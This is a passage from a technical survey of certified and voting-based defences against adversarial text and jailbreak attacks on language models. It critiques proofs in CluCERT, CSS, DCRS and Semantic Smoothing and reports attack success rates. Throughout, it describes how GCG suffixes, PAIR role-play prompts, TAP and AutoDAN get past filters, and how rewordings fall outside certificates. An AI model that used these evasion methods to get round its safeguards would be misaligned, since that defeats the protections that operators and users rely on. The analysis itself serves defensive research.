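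| AG News, SelfDenoise | 84.1% | 34.4% | 30.9% |
| AG News, CluCERT | 84.3% | 29.8% | 26.9% |

CluCERT did best in every column, and under attack it beat SelfDenoise by three to five points. Much of that lead depends on the word-selection step. Without that step, TextBugger succeeded on 45.5% of SST-2 sentences, slightly more than against SelfDenoise. The table has no row for undefended Vicuna, so it does not show how much each defence helped.

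The figures for RanMASK and SelfDenoise are also close to those that Ji and colleagues obtained with another model, Alpaca, on 200 texts per task. The four clean accuracies are within one point of the earlier results, and so are all eight attack figures if "success" means the share of texts misclassified under attack. Sampling error alone should have produced some larger gaps. If these rows describe Alpaca, the table compares defences on two different models.

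Wang and colleagues estimate that CluCERT is 6.8 times as fast as SelfDenoise when preparing 1,000 copies of one input. It is faster because it looks up synonyms instead of using a language model to fill in masked words.

### Why synonyms break the proof

The masking proof relies on copies in which the mask hides every changed word, so they are identical before and after the attack. Wang and colleagues repeat this argument, and their formal definition supports it because the replacement function receives only the masked sentence. But the algorithm in their appendix looks up synonyms of the original word and checks them against the complete original sentence.

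Suppose a 20-word film review contains one word of judgement, "superb", and each copy keeps two words and replaces the other 18. Every copy then contains "superb" or a synonym such as "excellent", and all 1,000 votes are positive. According to the formula, changing any five words cannot alter the result. But if an attacker changes just one word, "superb", to "dreadful", every copy contains "dreadful" or a synonym such as "awful", and all 1,000 votes become negative.

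RanMASK would have hidden "superb" in 90% of the copies. This would have left the classifier with little evidence, and the vote would have been far from unanimous. CluCERT's formula calculates the radius as if 90% of the words were hidden, although the classifier still has access to the meaning of nearly all of them. This could explain why replacing words with synonyms increases the reported radii.

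The rule for words without synonyms causes a further problem. If the attacker inserts a misspelling or a nonsense string with no listed synonym, the string stays in every copy, but the proof assumes that the defence hides it in most copies.

In the appendix to the revised preprint, Wang and colleagues assume that the replacements are deterministic once the positions are fixed, but this does not repair the proof. A rule that always turns "superb" into "excellent" and "dreadful" into "awful" is deterministic, yet a copy of a text containing "superb" still differs from a copy with "dreadful" in its place. The code behind the published radii might fill the gaps without using the original words. This objection would then not apply to the code, but the code would not be the synonym lookup that the paper describes.

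*SAFER* had already provided a valid certificate for synonym replacement. It limits the attacker to listed synonyms and measures how much the replacement lists of two synonyms overlap. Suppose the lists for "thoughtful" and "polite" have 100 entries each and share 80. Swapping one word for the other can then shift the vote by at most 20 percentage points, because 80% of the random replacements could have come from either list. Three such swaps can shift it by at most 1 − 0.8³, or 49 points, which is too little to overturn a unanimous vote between two labels, but four could shift it by up to 59 points and overturn it.

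SAFER builds its lists so that synonyms often share the same list. Swapping words that share a list has no effect on the copies, and CluCERT's proof needs this property. With BERT as the classifier, SAFER certified 87.35% of IMDB film reviews even if the attacker could replace every word with a listed synonym. An attack program had reduced ordinary BERT's accuracy on these reviews from 91% to 20.1%. SAFER's certificate doesn't cover words outside the lists, whereas CluCERT claims its theorem covers any replacement.

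### A worst case estimated from an average

Wang and colleagues define γ as the highest probability that a copy changes its label, over all pairs of texts that differ in at most d words and all copies that keep a changed word. If replacement and classification are both deterministic, this probability is 0 or 1 for each copy. If even one copy of one text then changes its label, γ equals 1 and the bound is no better than Levine and Feizi's.

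For the certificates, Wang and colleagues instead set γ to the winning label's share of the vote on the unaltered text. They justify this by assuming that the positions the attacker changes are roughly independent of how the copies vote. Zeng and colleagues had used the same substitute for β in RanMASK. It fails in both methods because an attacker will choose the words that matter most.

Mathematics problems make the error worse, because the votes can scatter over many wrong answers. Suppose a masking defence shows each word in 30% of the copies, and the solution depends on one number. The model answers correctly on the copies that show the number and guesses on the rest, with no wrong answer getting more than 2% of the vote. Using exact vote shares for simplicity, p − r is 0.28. With γ set to 0.3, the right-hand side is 2 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.18, so the formula certifies the answer against any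 one changed word. But an attacker who changes the number changes the answer in every copy that shows it, and the original answer loses all its votes. With γ = 1, the right-hand side would be 0.6, and the formula would correctly give no certificate.

The estimate can fail even when the independence assumption holds, because it counts only the votes that the winner loses. For example, a news item might get 60% of its votes for sports, 20% for business and 20% for world news. If an attacker can affect 30% of the copies voting for each label, the formula certifies the item, since the lead of 0.4 exceeds 2 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.36. But if all the affected copies switch to business, it gains 18 percentage points from sports and 6 from world news, and wins by 44% to 42%.

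### Selection steps that an attacker can influence

The certified radius counts changes to the shortened text, but an attacker edits the full text. Changing one word may also change which other words the model selects as important. In the airline example, suppose that replacing "thoughtful" with "polite" led the model to keep "airline's" and drop "passengers". Every word between them would shift by one position, so the attacker's single edit would change ten of the 11 positions in the shortened text and count as ten edits towards the radius.

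In principle, the defence could solve this problem simply by masking the full text first, then selecting important words separately in each masked copy. Word selection would then be part of the classifier, and the masking theorem holds for any classifier. But the defence would have to rank words in each of the 1,000 copies instead of once for the whole text, which would reduce its speed advantage.

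Clustering needs a different solution because it compares the copies with one another. Suppose 400 of 1,000 copies form the largest group and are all classified as positive, 380 form a second group and are all classified as negative, and the rest are scattered. Clustering keeps only the largest group, so the vote is unanimously positive. If an attacker's change moves 11 copies from the first group to the second, the second becomes the largest and the vote becomes unanimously negative. The masking bound limits how many of the 1,000 copies can change, but not how much the vote can change among the copies that clustering keeps.

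The confidence interval has the same problem, because the Clopper-Pearson formula assumes independent votes, but here whether one copy's vote counts depends on where the other copies fall.

Wang and colleagues offer a second theorem to show that clustering increases the radius. It assumes that clustering raises the winning label's share of the vote and lowers every rival's, and concludes that this larger lead gives a larger radius. But the radius is a whole number of words, so a small increase in the lead may not change it. The theorem also covers only the unaltered text, and does not address an attacker who changes which group is largest.

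### Proving stability where the answer should change

Wang and colleagues believe they were the first to apply certified robustness to mathematical word problems. These problems have a single numerical answer, which makes voting easy. But the certificate covers every word replacement, including those that change the correct answer.

If Tom has five apples and buys three more, he has eight. Changing "three" to "four" makes the answer nine. If a valid certificate of radius 1 covered this edit, it would prove that the model still answers eight, which is wrong. An average radius of 1.16 on GSM8K would therefore not be a good result for this kind of edit, even if the proof were sound.

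Tests of mathematical robustness usually separate edits that preserve a problem's correct answer from edits that change it. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) changes the names of people in GSM8K problems or rewrites "60%" as "60 percent", and counts how many of a model's correct answers become wrong. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the numbers, so the correct answers change and a good model's answers should too. Hamming distance doesn't distinguish these edits, since each may involve a single word.

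CluCERT's replacement step may also mishandle numbers. The words used in contexts most like those of "five" probably include other numbers, and substituting one changes the problem. If the similarity check rejects them all, the number stays visible in every copy, contrary to what the proof assumes. The choice of test problems may also have affected the radii. The GSM8K test set has only 1,319 questions, so a sample of 2,000 different problems must include at least 681 from the training set. GPT-3.5 may have seen some of those before and could have answered them even with important words missing.

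In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) demonstrated the general problem on images of handwritten digits. They took a model with 87% certified accuracy and altered images within its certified radius, trying to make people read a different digit. The model agreed with people on 60% of the images altered by a program and 12% of those altered by hand. The certificates were valid, but they guaranteed that the model would keep the old label on images whose correct label had changed.

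### Rewordings and harmful requests

The abstract of *CluCERT* mentions experiments on "jailbreak defense scenarios", but there are none in the preprint or in the version that Wang and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in March 2026. Both versions report the same certificates for sentiment, news and mathematics, and the same misspelling attacks on the first two. The conference version omits the appendices, including the proof of the first theorem.

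Even if the radii were valid, they would cover very few rewordings of a prompt. In the cinema example, a radius of 1 around "Reveal how the film ends" covers "Reveal how the movie ends". "Describe the movie's final scene" is much the same request and also has five words, but it differs at every position, so even a radius of 4 doesn't cover it.

To compare certificates whose radii count different kinds of edit, Huang and colleagues use the number of texts each certificate covers. This number can be large even when all the texts are close to the original. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, a radius of 2 covers about 170 billion variants of a 20-word prompt, but each variant keeps at least 18 of the original words in their original places, which PAIR's prompts rarely do.

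Preserving the meaning is the right aim for sentiment classification. A misspelled or oddly worded review still expresses the same opinion, so a defence that recovers the opinion also recovers the correct label. But the meaning of a rephrased jailbreak includes both the harmful request and the story or role that leads the model to comply, and replacing words with synonyms keeps both. Clustering may help the attacker, because it could discard the few copies in which a replacement disrupted the story.

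Most fragments of a gibberish suffix have no synonyms, so the replacement step would leave them intact. The word-selection step might remove them as unimportant, which would defend against GCG, but Wang and colleagues did not test this and their theorem does not cover it.

A certificate that covered every rewording of a harmful request would need a measure of distance based on meaning. Ideally, this measure would always place inputs with the same correct label closer together than inputs with different labels. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as classifying the inputs perfectly. For jailbreaks, it would place every harmful rewording closer to a known harmful request than any harmless prompt is. A defender could then block harmful prompts by measuring their distance from known examples, so the measure would already provide a perfect safety filter.

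## Two 2026 certificates that change what counts as an edit

Certificates based on Hamming distance count every changed word as one edit, regardless of where it is or what replaces it. Two defences from 2026 count edits differently. Certified Semantic Smoothing treats part of the prompt as fixed and counts only changes to the rest. Discrete-continuous randomized smoothing also measures how far a replacement is from the original token in the model's internal representation.

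### Hiding only part of the prompt

In February 2026, Cheng and colleagues introduced Certified Semantic Smoothing (CSS) in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*. They divide each prompt into structural tokens, which they assume an attacker cannot change, and a payload, which an attacker can. In a chatbot, the structural tokens might be the operator's instructions and the payload the user's question.

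1. The model processes the structural tokens once and reuses the result for every copy.
2. For each copy, the program picks k payload tokens at random and prevents the model from reading the others.
3. The model labels the copy safe or harmful.
4. The program counts the votes and uses the Clopper-Pearson formula to find a lower bound on the winning label's share. If the bound is not above one half, it abstains.
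5. Otherwise it returns the winning label and the largest number of payload edits for which its formula gives a certificate.

CSS is mostly RanMASK with a protected region. At a 90% mask rate, RanMASK would hide most of the operator's instructions along with the user's words, whereas CSS always leaves the instructions readable.

### An error in the condition

CSS applies RanMASK's bound to the payload alone. Let ρ be the share of copies that hide every changed token, or 1 − Δ in the earlier notation. In the worst case, the winning label loses 1 − ρ of the vote to its rival. With p_A as the lower bound on the winner's share and p_B as the upper bound on the rival's, the label survives if

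p_A − p_B > 2 − 2ρ.

Cheng and colleagues reach this condition in the last line of their proof, and Levine and Feizi had proved the same one for images. But the theorem and the algorithm in the CSS paper use a different condition:

p_A − p_B > 1 − 2ρ.

The printed condition requires a lead exactly 1 smaller than the derived condition does, and 1 is the largest lead any label can have. For example, if each copy shows 14 of a payload's 20 tokens, a changed token is hidden in 30% of the copies, so ρ is 0.3. The printed condition then requires a lead of 0.4, which a unanimous vote easily meets, while the derived condition requires 1.4, which is impossible.

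The derived condition is the right one, because a model that switches its label whenever the new token appears would overturn the vote. Cheng and colleagues describe such a model to argue that nobody could improve on their bound.

They used 100,000 copies and an accepted error of 0.1%, so a unanimous vote gives a lower bound of 0.99993. The next table compares the median radii they report with the largest radius that each condition allows for a unanimous vote, however long the payload. They measure lost usefulness with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

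| Payload visible | Reported median radius | Limit, printed condition | Limit, derived condition | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 90 | 6 | 34.2% |
| 30% | 21 | 26 | 1 | 56.1% |
| 50% | 15 | 13 | 0 | 65.8% |
| 70% | 8 | 7 | 0 | 67.9% |
| 90% | 1 | 4 | 0 | 68.3% |

As with RanMASK, no vote can certify even one changed token when half or more of the text is visible, yet Cheng and colleagues recommend showing 70%. At that setting they report average radii of 14 to 15 tokens and a certified accuracy of 73.5% against five changed tokens. No valid proof supports these results. The reported medians at 50% and 70% also exceed what the printed condition allows, so the mistaken formula cannot fully explain them.

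CSS has a surprisingly large median radius of 28 tokens when 90% of the words are hidden, compared with the 4 words that Huang and colleagues found for RanMASK on news items.

A valid version of CSS would have to hide most of the payload. At 10% visibility, MMLU accuracy falls to 34.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. An operator could avoid that loss by using the sparse copies only to label the prompt and then answering the full text, but a short request would still be difficult to label from so few tokens.

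### Training on incomplete prompts

Cheng and colleagues use noise-augmented alignment tuning to prepare the model for missing words. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three passes through the training data so that it would recognise a prompt's intent from the tokens that remain. They took the harmful examples from 80% of AdvBench, or 416 requests, and kept the other 104 for testing. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

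Like SelfDenoise's gap-filling, this training can enlarge a valid certificate by making the votes closer to unanimous. This could help a great deal at 10% visibility, but at 70% even a unanimous vote is not enough for a certificate, so training cannot produce one.

The training may matter more than the vote in tests against actual attacks. Cheng and colleagues compared CSS with several defences, using a version of Llama Guard to decide whether a response was a refusal. The table gives attack success rates and accuracy on harmless questions.

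| Defence | GCG | TAP | AutoDAN | Harmless questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2% | 68.9% | 72.1% | 96.5% |
| Perplexity filter | 45.3% | 38.4% | 41.2% | 91.2% |
| SmoothLLM | 3.5% | 4.1% | 8.2% | 74.3% |
| CSS, 70% visible | 1.2% | 0.8% | 1.5% | 94.1% |
| CSS, 50% visible | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 86.5% |

Every attack, including TAP, which rewords the request, succeeds least often against CSS, and at 70% CSS loses little accuracy. But the comparison leaves out the fine-tuned model without the vote, which might refuse most of these attacks on its own after training on 416 AdvBench requests. The table also doesn't show whether each attack was run against CSS itself or reused prompts made for an undefended model.

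Some of the figures are hard to reconcile. Cheng and colleagues name MMLU as their test of harmless use, yet accuracy on harmless questions at 70% visibility is 94.1% in this comparison and 67.9% in their table of visibility levels. SmoothLLM's certified accuracy against GCG is 62.1% in the table but 4.2% in the discussion, where 4.2 seems to be the average radius from the next column. The perplexity filter let through 45.3% of GCG attacks, but an average of only 0.5% in the earlier comparison with SmoothLLM, which used other models. The reported 1.95 seconds per prompt is hardly enough for 100,000 runs of an 8-billion-parameter model, so it probably describes a much smaller vote. These discrepancies are a reason to treat the low success rates as provisional until someone repeats the experiment.

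### Who decides what is fixed

The proof takes the division of the prompt as given and compares only prompts with identical structural tokens. Whether an attacker can influence that division depends on how an operator divides the prompt.

The safest rule is to count the operator's own text as structure and everything from outside as payload, including web pages and documents that the chatbot reads. An attacker can then edit only the payload, as the theorem assumes, but can still make it look like an instruction from the operator. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* that language models cannot reliably tell trusted instructions from untrusted input. The masking argument still holds, because the imitation counts as payload and the program hides parts of it. However, the imitation may well make the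 model vote "safe" in the copies where enough of it is visible.

A program that searched the user's own text for structural words would be much riskier. If it always kept phrases such as "answer in the following format", an attacker could write the jailbreak in that form and have it appear in every copy. Changing one word might also change which other words the program treats as structure. The two versions of the prompt would then have different structures, and the theorem would no longer apply to them.

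Even with a safe division, the certificate applies only to texts of equal length, as RanMASK's does, so it doesn't cover an appended suffix. Cheng and colleagues list separate certified radii for GCG, TAP and AutoDAN, which suggests that they computed the radii around prompts that already contained the attack. If so, even a valid certificate would cover only close variants of jailbreaks that the model had already refused in tests.

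Cheng and colleagues call the payload tokens semantic and define the semantic distance between two prompts as the number of those tokens that differ. This is Hamming distance restricted to the payload, and it is no better a guide to meaning than ordinary Hamming distance. The word "semantic" in the name therefore does not refer to a guarantee about meaning.

### Adding distance to the count

*Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, raises a different objection to counting edits. A certificate for one changed token must cover the most disruptive replacement in the vocabulary, even if the attacker only swaps "film" for "movie". The proposed method, DCRS, accounts for how far the replacement moves the token's embedding, the vector the model uses to represent it.

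DCRS makes copies of the input that each keep a random subset of the tokens, and adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings. Its perturbation set limits both the number of changed tokens and how far their embeddings move. The abstract the conference published gives neither the formula nor experimental results.

A simple bound shows what the combination can achieve, though the one in DCRS may be tighter. Suppose an attacker changes one token, a share q of the copies show it, and its embedding moves a distance δ. The noise has standard deviation σ, so in the copies that show the token, the clouds of noisy embeddings before and after the change partly overlap. The vote can then shift by at most

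q · (2Φ(δ / 2σ) − 1),

where Φ is the cumulative function of the normal distribution. With only two labels, a unanimous vote survives any shift below one half. These are the values when 70% of the copies show the token.

| Distance moved | Largest shift in the vote | Certified after a unanimous vote? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 0.14 | yes |
| σ | 0.27 | yes |
| 2σ | 0.48 | yes |
| 4σ | 0.67 | no |
| No limit | 0.70 | no |

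The bottom row shows the ordinary masking bound, which gives no certificate at this setting. The same vote does certify the label if the attacker can use only nearby replacements.

Combining a certificate for the count with a separate one for the distance does not give this result. Delattre and colleagues prove this for a filter that reads text and images together, where harmless words and a harmless picture can combine into a hateful message. An attacker can stay within the certified limits for both text and images and still change the decision about the pair. The researchers therefore calculate a single worst case for up to d changed tokens and an image shift of length ε.

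Their filter also doesn't require a majority to call an input unsafe. It flags the input if the unsafe share of the votes exceeds a threshold τ, which can be far below one half. For continuous noise alone, the certified radius is then

R = σ · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ)).

If 98% of the copies vote unsafe and σ is 1, lowering τ from 50% to 10% raises the radius from 2.1 to 3.3. The same change would give CSS a valid certificate at its recommended setting. If all copies are initially voted harmful and each shows 14 of the 20 payload tokens, changing one token leaves at least 30% of the votes harmful, which is above the 10% threshold. Changing two tokens could reduce that share to 8%, which is below it. The lower threshold would also cause more false alarms, because the filter would refuse a harmless prompt whenever more than a tenth of its copies looked harmful.

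### Suffixes and placeholders

DCRS pads the request with dummy tokens, so a suffix replaces placeholders and the length stays the same. Zeng and colleagues had suggested a similar use of blanks for RanMASK. The DCRS guarantee covers any suffix that fits within the fixed length, but only if the model refuses the padded request to begin with.

Embedding distances probably help less against suffixes than against substitutions. A certificate against arbitrary suffixes has to cover any token that replaces a dummy, including the one whose embedding is furthest away. Noise can hide such a distant replacement only if σ is large, but that much noise would also blur the words of the request. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025), which adds noise to embeddings as a jailbreak defence, raises the concern that large noise may change the direction of a token's vector, which may encode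 its meaning.

### Are nearby words similar in meaning?

Limiting edits by embedding distance makes sense if harmless rewordings are close together and changes of meaning are far apart. In *Random Smooth-based Certified Defense against Text Adversarial Attack*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues rely on the first condition. They observe that synonyms have similar embeddings, and treat replacing a word with its synonym as a small continuous shift.

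The second half is less reliable. Models learn a word's embedding from the contexts it appears in, and opposites such as "opens" and "closes" appear in much the same contexts. The next table compares the two measures on variants of "The museum opens at nine", treating each word as one token. The distances are rough expectations, not measurements.

| Variant | Tokens changed | Distance moved | Same information? |
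|---|---|---|---|
| The museum closes at nine | 1 | probably small | no |
| The museum purple at nine | 1 | probably large | no |
| Visitors can enter from nine | 4 | probably large at several positions | nearly |

Counting tokens gives the first two variants the same distance. Embeddings can separate "closes" from "purple", which is the finer distinction DCRS is designed to make. But both measures put the sentence with the opposite meaning close to the original and the paraphrase further away. The comparison is position by position, so even a paraphrase made of close synonyms can be measured as distant if it changes the word order. A role-play that adds 200 words also exceeds the fixed length.

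The distances that researchers have managed to certify are also very small. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* certifies a small classifier of toxic comments that reads one token at a time and updates a running summary. If every number in every embedding may shift by δ, each step adds some uncertainty to the summary, at most δb, and multiplies the uncertainty already there by at most a. When a is below 1, the total can never exceed

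δb / (1 − a),

however long the comment is. When a is 1 or more, this limit on the uncertainty disappears. Training the classifier to keep a below 1 raised the share of certified comments at δ = 0.001 from 0.3% to 25.7%, counting only comments that it classified correctly.

To interpret δ, the paper measures distances between pairs of ordinary words. A δ of 0.0001 is well below the average distance between a word and the same word with a letter missing. A δ of 0.001 reaches only the closest synonyms, and about three-quarters of the comments have no certificate at that radius. The comparison is approximate because the certificate allows every token to move at once, while a substitution moves only one.

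The same paper tested a larger jailbreak filter, to which its certificates don't apply. An attack that shifted the embeddings slightly, without having to match real tokens, failed on all 20 harmful prompts. A second attack swapped whole tokens, choosing each replacement from the 15 tokens with the most similar embeddings. Within ten steps it got 28 of 30 plainly worded requests past the filter. The nearest real tokens were probably further away than the first attack could reach. The experiments recorded only the filter's label, so they don't show whether a chatbot would still have given a harmful answer.

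### Comparing whole sentences

Representing a whole sentence as one vector avoids the problem of word order and length. Two paraphrases can then lie close together even if they share no words. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, studied certificates in such a space for a filter that detects when a user is asking whether the chatbot is human.

They found that a network's label can more often be proved constant across a small region around a sentence than across a large one, but that a small region contains few other sentences, or none. Most points in the space correspond to no sentence, so a certificate can cover infinitely many points and still miss the next paraphrase a user types.

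A region can also contain sentences with a different meaning. For example, they asked Vicuna to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" and one result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" The rephrasing no longer asks what the chatbot is. If both versions lie in the certified region, the certificate guarantees that the filter mislabels the rephrasing.

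Casadio and colleagues generated variations of a sentence, by changing characters or words or rewriting it entirely, and drew a box around the variations' vectors. These boxes were easier to certify and contained more new variations than fixed-size regions around each sentence. Training the network on points inside the boxes improved the results further.

To defend against jailbreaks, a defender could draw such boxes around known rewordings of a harmful request. Coverage would depend on which rewordings the defender had thought of, and an attacker could try new stories against the filter until one fell outside the boxes.

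## Voting over rewritten prompts: semantic smoothing and disrupt-and-rectify

Semantic Smoothing makes several reworded copies of the incoming prompt, has the chatbot answer each one and takes a vote on the answers, as SmoothLLM does with misspelt copies. Unlike a defender who draws regions around known rewordings, one who uses this method doesn't have to guess which rewordings an attacker will use. If a jailbreak depends on its exact wording or on details of its story, some of the copies may lose the part that makes it work, while a harmless question should keep its meaning.

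### Seven rewritings and a policy

*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* presented the defence in 2024. The chatbot itself rewrites the prompt by correcting its spelling, putting its verbs into the past tense, swapping words for synonyms, translating it into French, summarising it, paraphrasing it or converting it to a format with headings and lists. By default the defence makes ten copies, and GPT-3.5 judges whether each answer is a refusal.

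A small policy network reads the prompt and assigns a probability to each of the seven rewritings. The researchers trained it on 50 GCG prompts, 50 PAIR prompts and 50 harmless instructions, rewarding it when the chatbot refused the attacks and answered the harmless instructions correctly. It learned to favour summaries and reformatting for jailbreaks, and spelling and tense changes for harmless prompts.

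The policy rewrites suspicious prompts heavily and leaves others almost intact, so it works partly as a jailbreak detector. The next table gives the success rates of reused attack prompts against Vicuna for 50 AdvBench requests. The last two columns give the share of instructions that the chatbot followed and the share of its answers that a judge preferred to those of an older model.

| Defence | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Instructions followed | Answers preferred |
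|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 46.8% | 86.9% |
| SmoothLLM, swap noise | 0% | 46% | 56% | 18.7% | 58.7% |
| Spelling correction only | 14% | 52% | 50% | 42.9% | 81.9% |
| Summaries only | 4% | 28% | 28% | 29.1% | 63.1% |
| Random choice of rewriting | 8% | 44% | 44% | 30.7% | 68.2% |
| Learned policy | 2% | 20% | 26% | 44.2% | 84.4% |

With the policy, Vicuna lost less than three points on either measure of usefulness. GPT-3.5 lost about as little, and PAIR's success rate on it fell from 92% to 28%. Llama 2 lost more, following 31.1% of instructions with the defence and 44.7% without, which the researchers attribute to its weaker ability to carry out the rewriting instructions.

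Without the policy, a defender has to choose between the usefulness of spelling correction and the safety of summaries. An attacker could exploit the policy by writing jailbreaks that it treats as harmless instructions. Those jailbreaks would then get the lightest rewriting, which let half of the PAIR prompts through.

### What survives a rewriting

The paper suggests that a summary can remove the fictional setting that persuades the model, but in its own example the summary removed only part of that setting. A PAIR prompt asked the chatbot to play a character who must commit mail fraud in a world where crime is legal. The summary dropped the remark about legality but kept the character, the plot and the instruction to begin the answer with "Sure".

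When Vicuna paraphrased 100 GCG prompts, it dropped the gibberish suffix from 17 of them. In the other 83, it turned the suffix into a readable request, such as to use a cheerful tone or write the answer as a software test. The researchers then showed people an answer to one GCG prompt and paraphrases of two, and asked which prompt had produced the answer. The participants chose correctly 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The suffixes seem to have carried some meaning for the model, and the paraphrases preserved part of it. Paraphrasing still cut GCG's success rate to 12%, so these attacks depended mostly on the exact string.

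When the attacks could target the defended Vicuna directly, PAIR succeeded on 34% of requests and AutoDAN on 42%, compared with 76% and 90% without the defence. On Llama 2, the adaptive version of PAIR succeeded on only 2% of requests, compared with 24% for the reused prompts. An attacker who knows about a defence can still try old prompts, so the higher figure is the better guide to the risk.

The version of the paper published in December 2025 used 150 requests and replaced AutoDAN with PromptRS, which improves a jailbreak by random search. Attack success rates on Vicuna were similar, at 4% for GCG, 22% for PAIR and 28.7% for PromptRS. On GPT-3.5, reused PAIR prompts succeeded on only 6.7% of requests, but adaptive ones succeeded on 22%. This version also reports scores on PIQA, where Vicuna fell only from 68.4% to 67.4%.

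*Blind, Not Weak* (2026) tested Semantic Smoothing more harshly, running a suite of attacks on two models that read images as well as text and counting a request as broken if any attack worked. Attackers still broke 81% of requests on one model and 83% on the other. On the first model, the defence's whole advantage came from stopping a single attack, CodeAttack. Pratap and colleagues found no benefit on role-play prompts either.

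### Why the set of paraphrases resists certification

Semantic Smoothing resembles randomized smoothing, but nobody has derived a certificate for it. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* states what such a proof requires. Let f be the classifier, and let p(z | x) be the probability that the defence turns prompt x into copy z. The smoothed score is

g(x) = Σ f(z) · p(z | x), summed over all copies z.

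A certificate is a lower bound on g(x′) for every x′ within a stated distance of x. The defender must know which altered prompts x′ to cover and how much the copies of x′ overlap with the copies of x.

Random deletion meets both requirements, as the earlier calculation with 0.9³ shows. The paper handles random token replacement similarly, and certifies a GPT-4o safety filter on AdvBench to an average radius of 2.02 changed tokens.

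A rewriting model meets neither. Suppose it turns "Reveal how the film ends" into one of two paraphrases:

- "Tell me the film's ending", with probability 0.6
- "Explain how the film concludes", with probability 0.4

Suppose it turns the reworded request "Describe the film's final scene" into the first of these with probability 0.3, and otherwise into sentences that it never produces for the original. The two sets of copies overlap by 0.3. Even if the filter blocks every copy of the original request, it is only guaranteed to block 30% of the copies of the reworded one, which is less than the majority needed.

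With an open model, a defender can calculate the probability of any one paraphrase, but the overlap is a sum over all of them, and a real rewriting model can produce far more than anyone can list. The defender would also have to find the smallest overlap across every rewording an attacker might send, and no list of those exists. A small change to the prompt doesn't guarantee a large overlap either, because one new word can lead the model to write quite different sentences.

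The settings in the Semantic Smoothing experiments make this worse. At each step, the rewriting model could choose only from the most likely tokens that together had half of the probability, so two similar prompts may have no possible rewritten copies in common.

*SAFER* avoids this problem by using fixed synonym lists. The same problem arises with images. *GSmooth* (2022) notes that, apart from added noise, earlier smoothing certificates covered only simple, mathematically convenient changes, such as shifting or rotating a picture.

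If a summariser turned every version of a request into the same plain sentence, the overlap would be complete, and the defender would need only a filter that recognises that sentence. But proving that a summariser does this for unseen prompts is as hard as the original problem.

### Disrupt, then rectify

In May 2026, Lin and colleagues proposed disrupt-and-rectify smoothing, which combines SmoothLLM's noise with Semantic Smoothing's rewriting. They describe it as a guaranteed defence, and they intend their theorem to cover any defence that votes over altered copies of a prompt.

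1. The program damages each copy at random. It inserts, swaps or overwrites characters, or it inserts, replaces or deletes words.
2. The chatbot rewrites each damaged copy in one of Semantic Smoothing's seven ways, chosen at random or by a learned policy.
3. The chatbot answers the rewritten copies, and a judge labels each answer as a refusal or an acceptance.
4. If more than half of the answers are acceptances, the chatbot answers the original prompt. Otherwise the user gets one of the refusals.

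The first step is meant to break the attack, and the second to give the chatbot ordinary text that it can understand. However, the second step could undo the first. In the cinema example, noise might produce "Reve#l how thQ film 5nds", and spelling correction could restore the original. Lin and colleagues reply that the noise changes a few words while rewriting changes the whole prompt, so rewriting is unlikely to undo the noise. That is plausible for a paraphrase, but a role-play attack can still work after both steps because its story doesn't depend on a few words.

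### The theorem

Let α be the probability that one altered copy of a given prompt gets a refusal. Lin and colleagues prove that a vote over N copies ends in a refusal with probability at least 1 − ε if

α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / 2N).

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent random results is likely to stray from its expected value. If α is well above one half, the share of refusals among N copies will rarely fall below one half.

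Lin and colleagues then try to say how much noise is enough. They write α(q) for the refusal probability when the defence alters a share q of the prompt, and assume that

α(q) ≥ α(0) + Lq, with α(0) = 0.

They call L a Lipschitz constant. Such a constant normally limits how fast a function can change, which would give an upper limit on α(q). The formula instead requires refusals to increase at least in proportion to the noise. Substituting it into the theorem gives the required noise level:

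q ≥ (1 / 2L) · (1 + √((2/N) · ln(1/ε))).

The guarantee rests on four assumptions.

| Assumption | What it concerns | Can the defender ensure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Each copy gets its own independent random changes and has the same α | The defence's sampling | Yes |
| α is above the threshold for this prompt | The attack, the rewriting model and the chatbot together | No |
| An answer labelled as a refusal is safe | The judge | Only by testing the judge |
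| Refusals start at zero and rise at least in proportion to the noise | Mainly the attack, and only for the noise formula | No |

The theorem relies mainly on its second assumption, that most copies already get a refusal. If so, the vote will probably be a refusal too. The theorem does not compare pairs of prompts, so it has no perturbation set or certified radius.

Lin and colleagues' own tests show that the effect of noise depends on the attack. With 10% noise and ten copies, GCG succeeded 3% to 10% of the time when the defence altered characters, while PAIR succeeded 72% to 78% of the time. Altering words worked less well against GCG, which succeeded 17% to 26% of the time, but better against PAIR, which succeeded 50% to 60% of the time. No single L describes both attacks, and the defender doesn't know which one a prompt uses.

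They also use the noise formula to explain why rewriting helps. They argue that rewriting changes more of the prompt, so the defence needs less noise to reach the same total. But they found the opposite pattern when they compared the model's internal representations of a small sample of prompts before and after the two steps. The representations had moved noticeably further in the cases where the defence failed.

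The noise step could support a real certificate if both the rewriting model and the policy receive only the damaged copy, because the rewriting could then count as part of the classifier, as with SelfDenoise. But the defence would have to delete more than half of the words, as other such certificates require, and these tests used only 5% or 10% noise.

### Voting amplifies the single copy

Suppose the chatbot handles one rewritten copy safely with probability 0.7. With five copies, the vote is safe if at least three of them are, which has probability

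10 · 0.7³ · 0.3² + 5 · 0.7⁴ · 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837.

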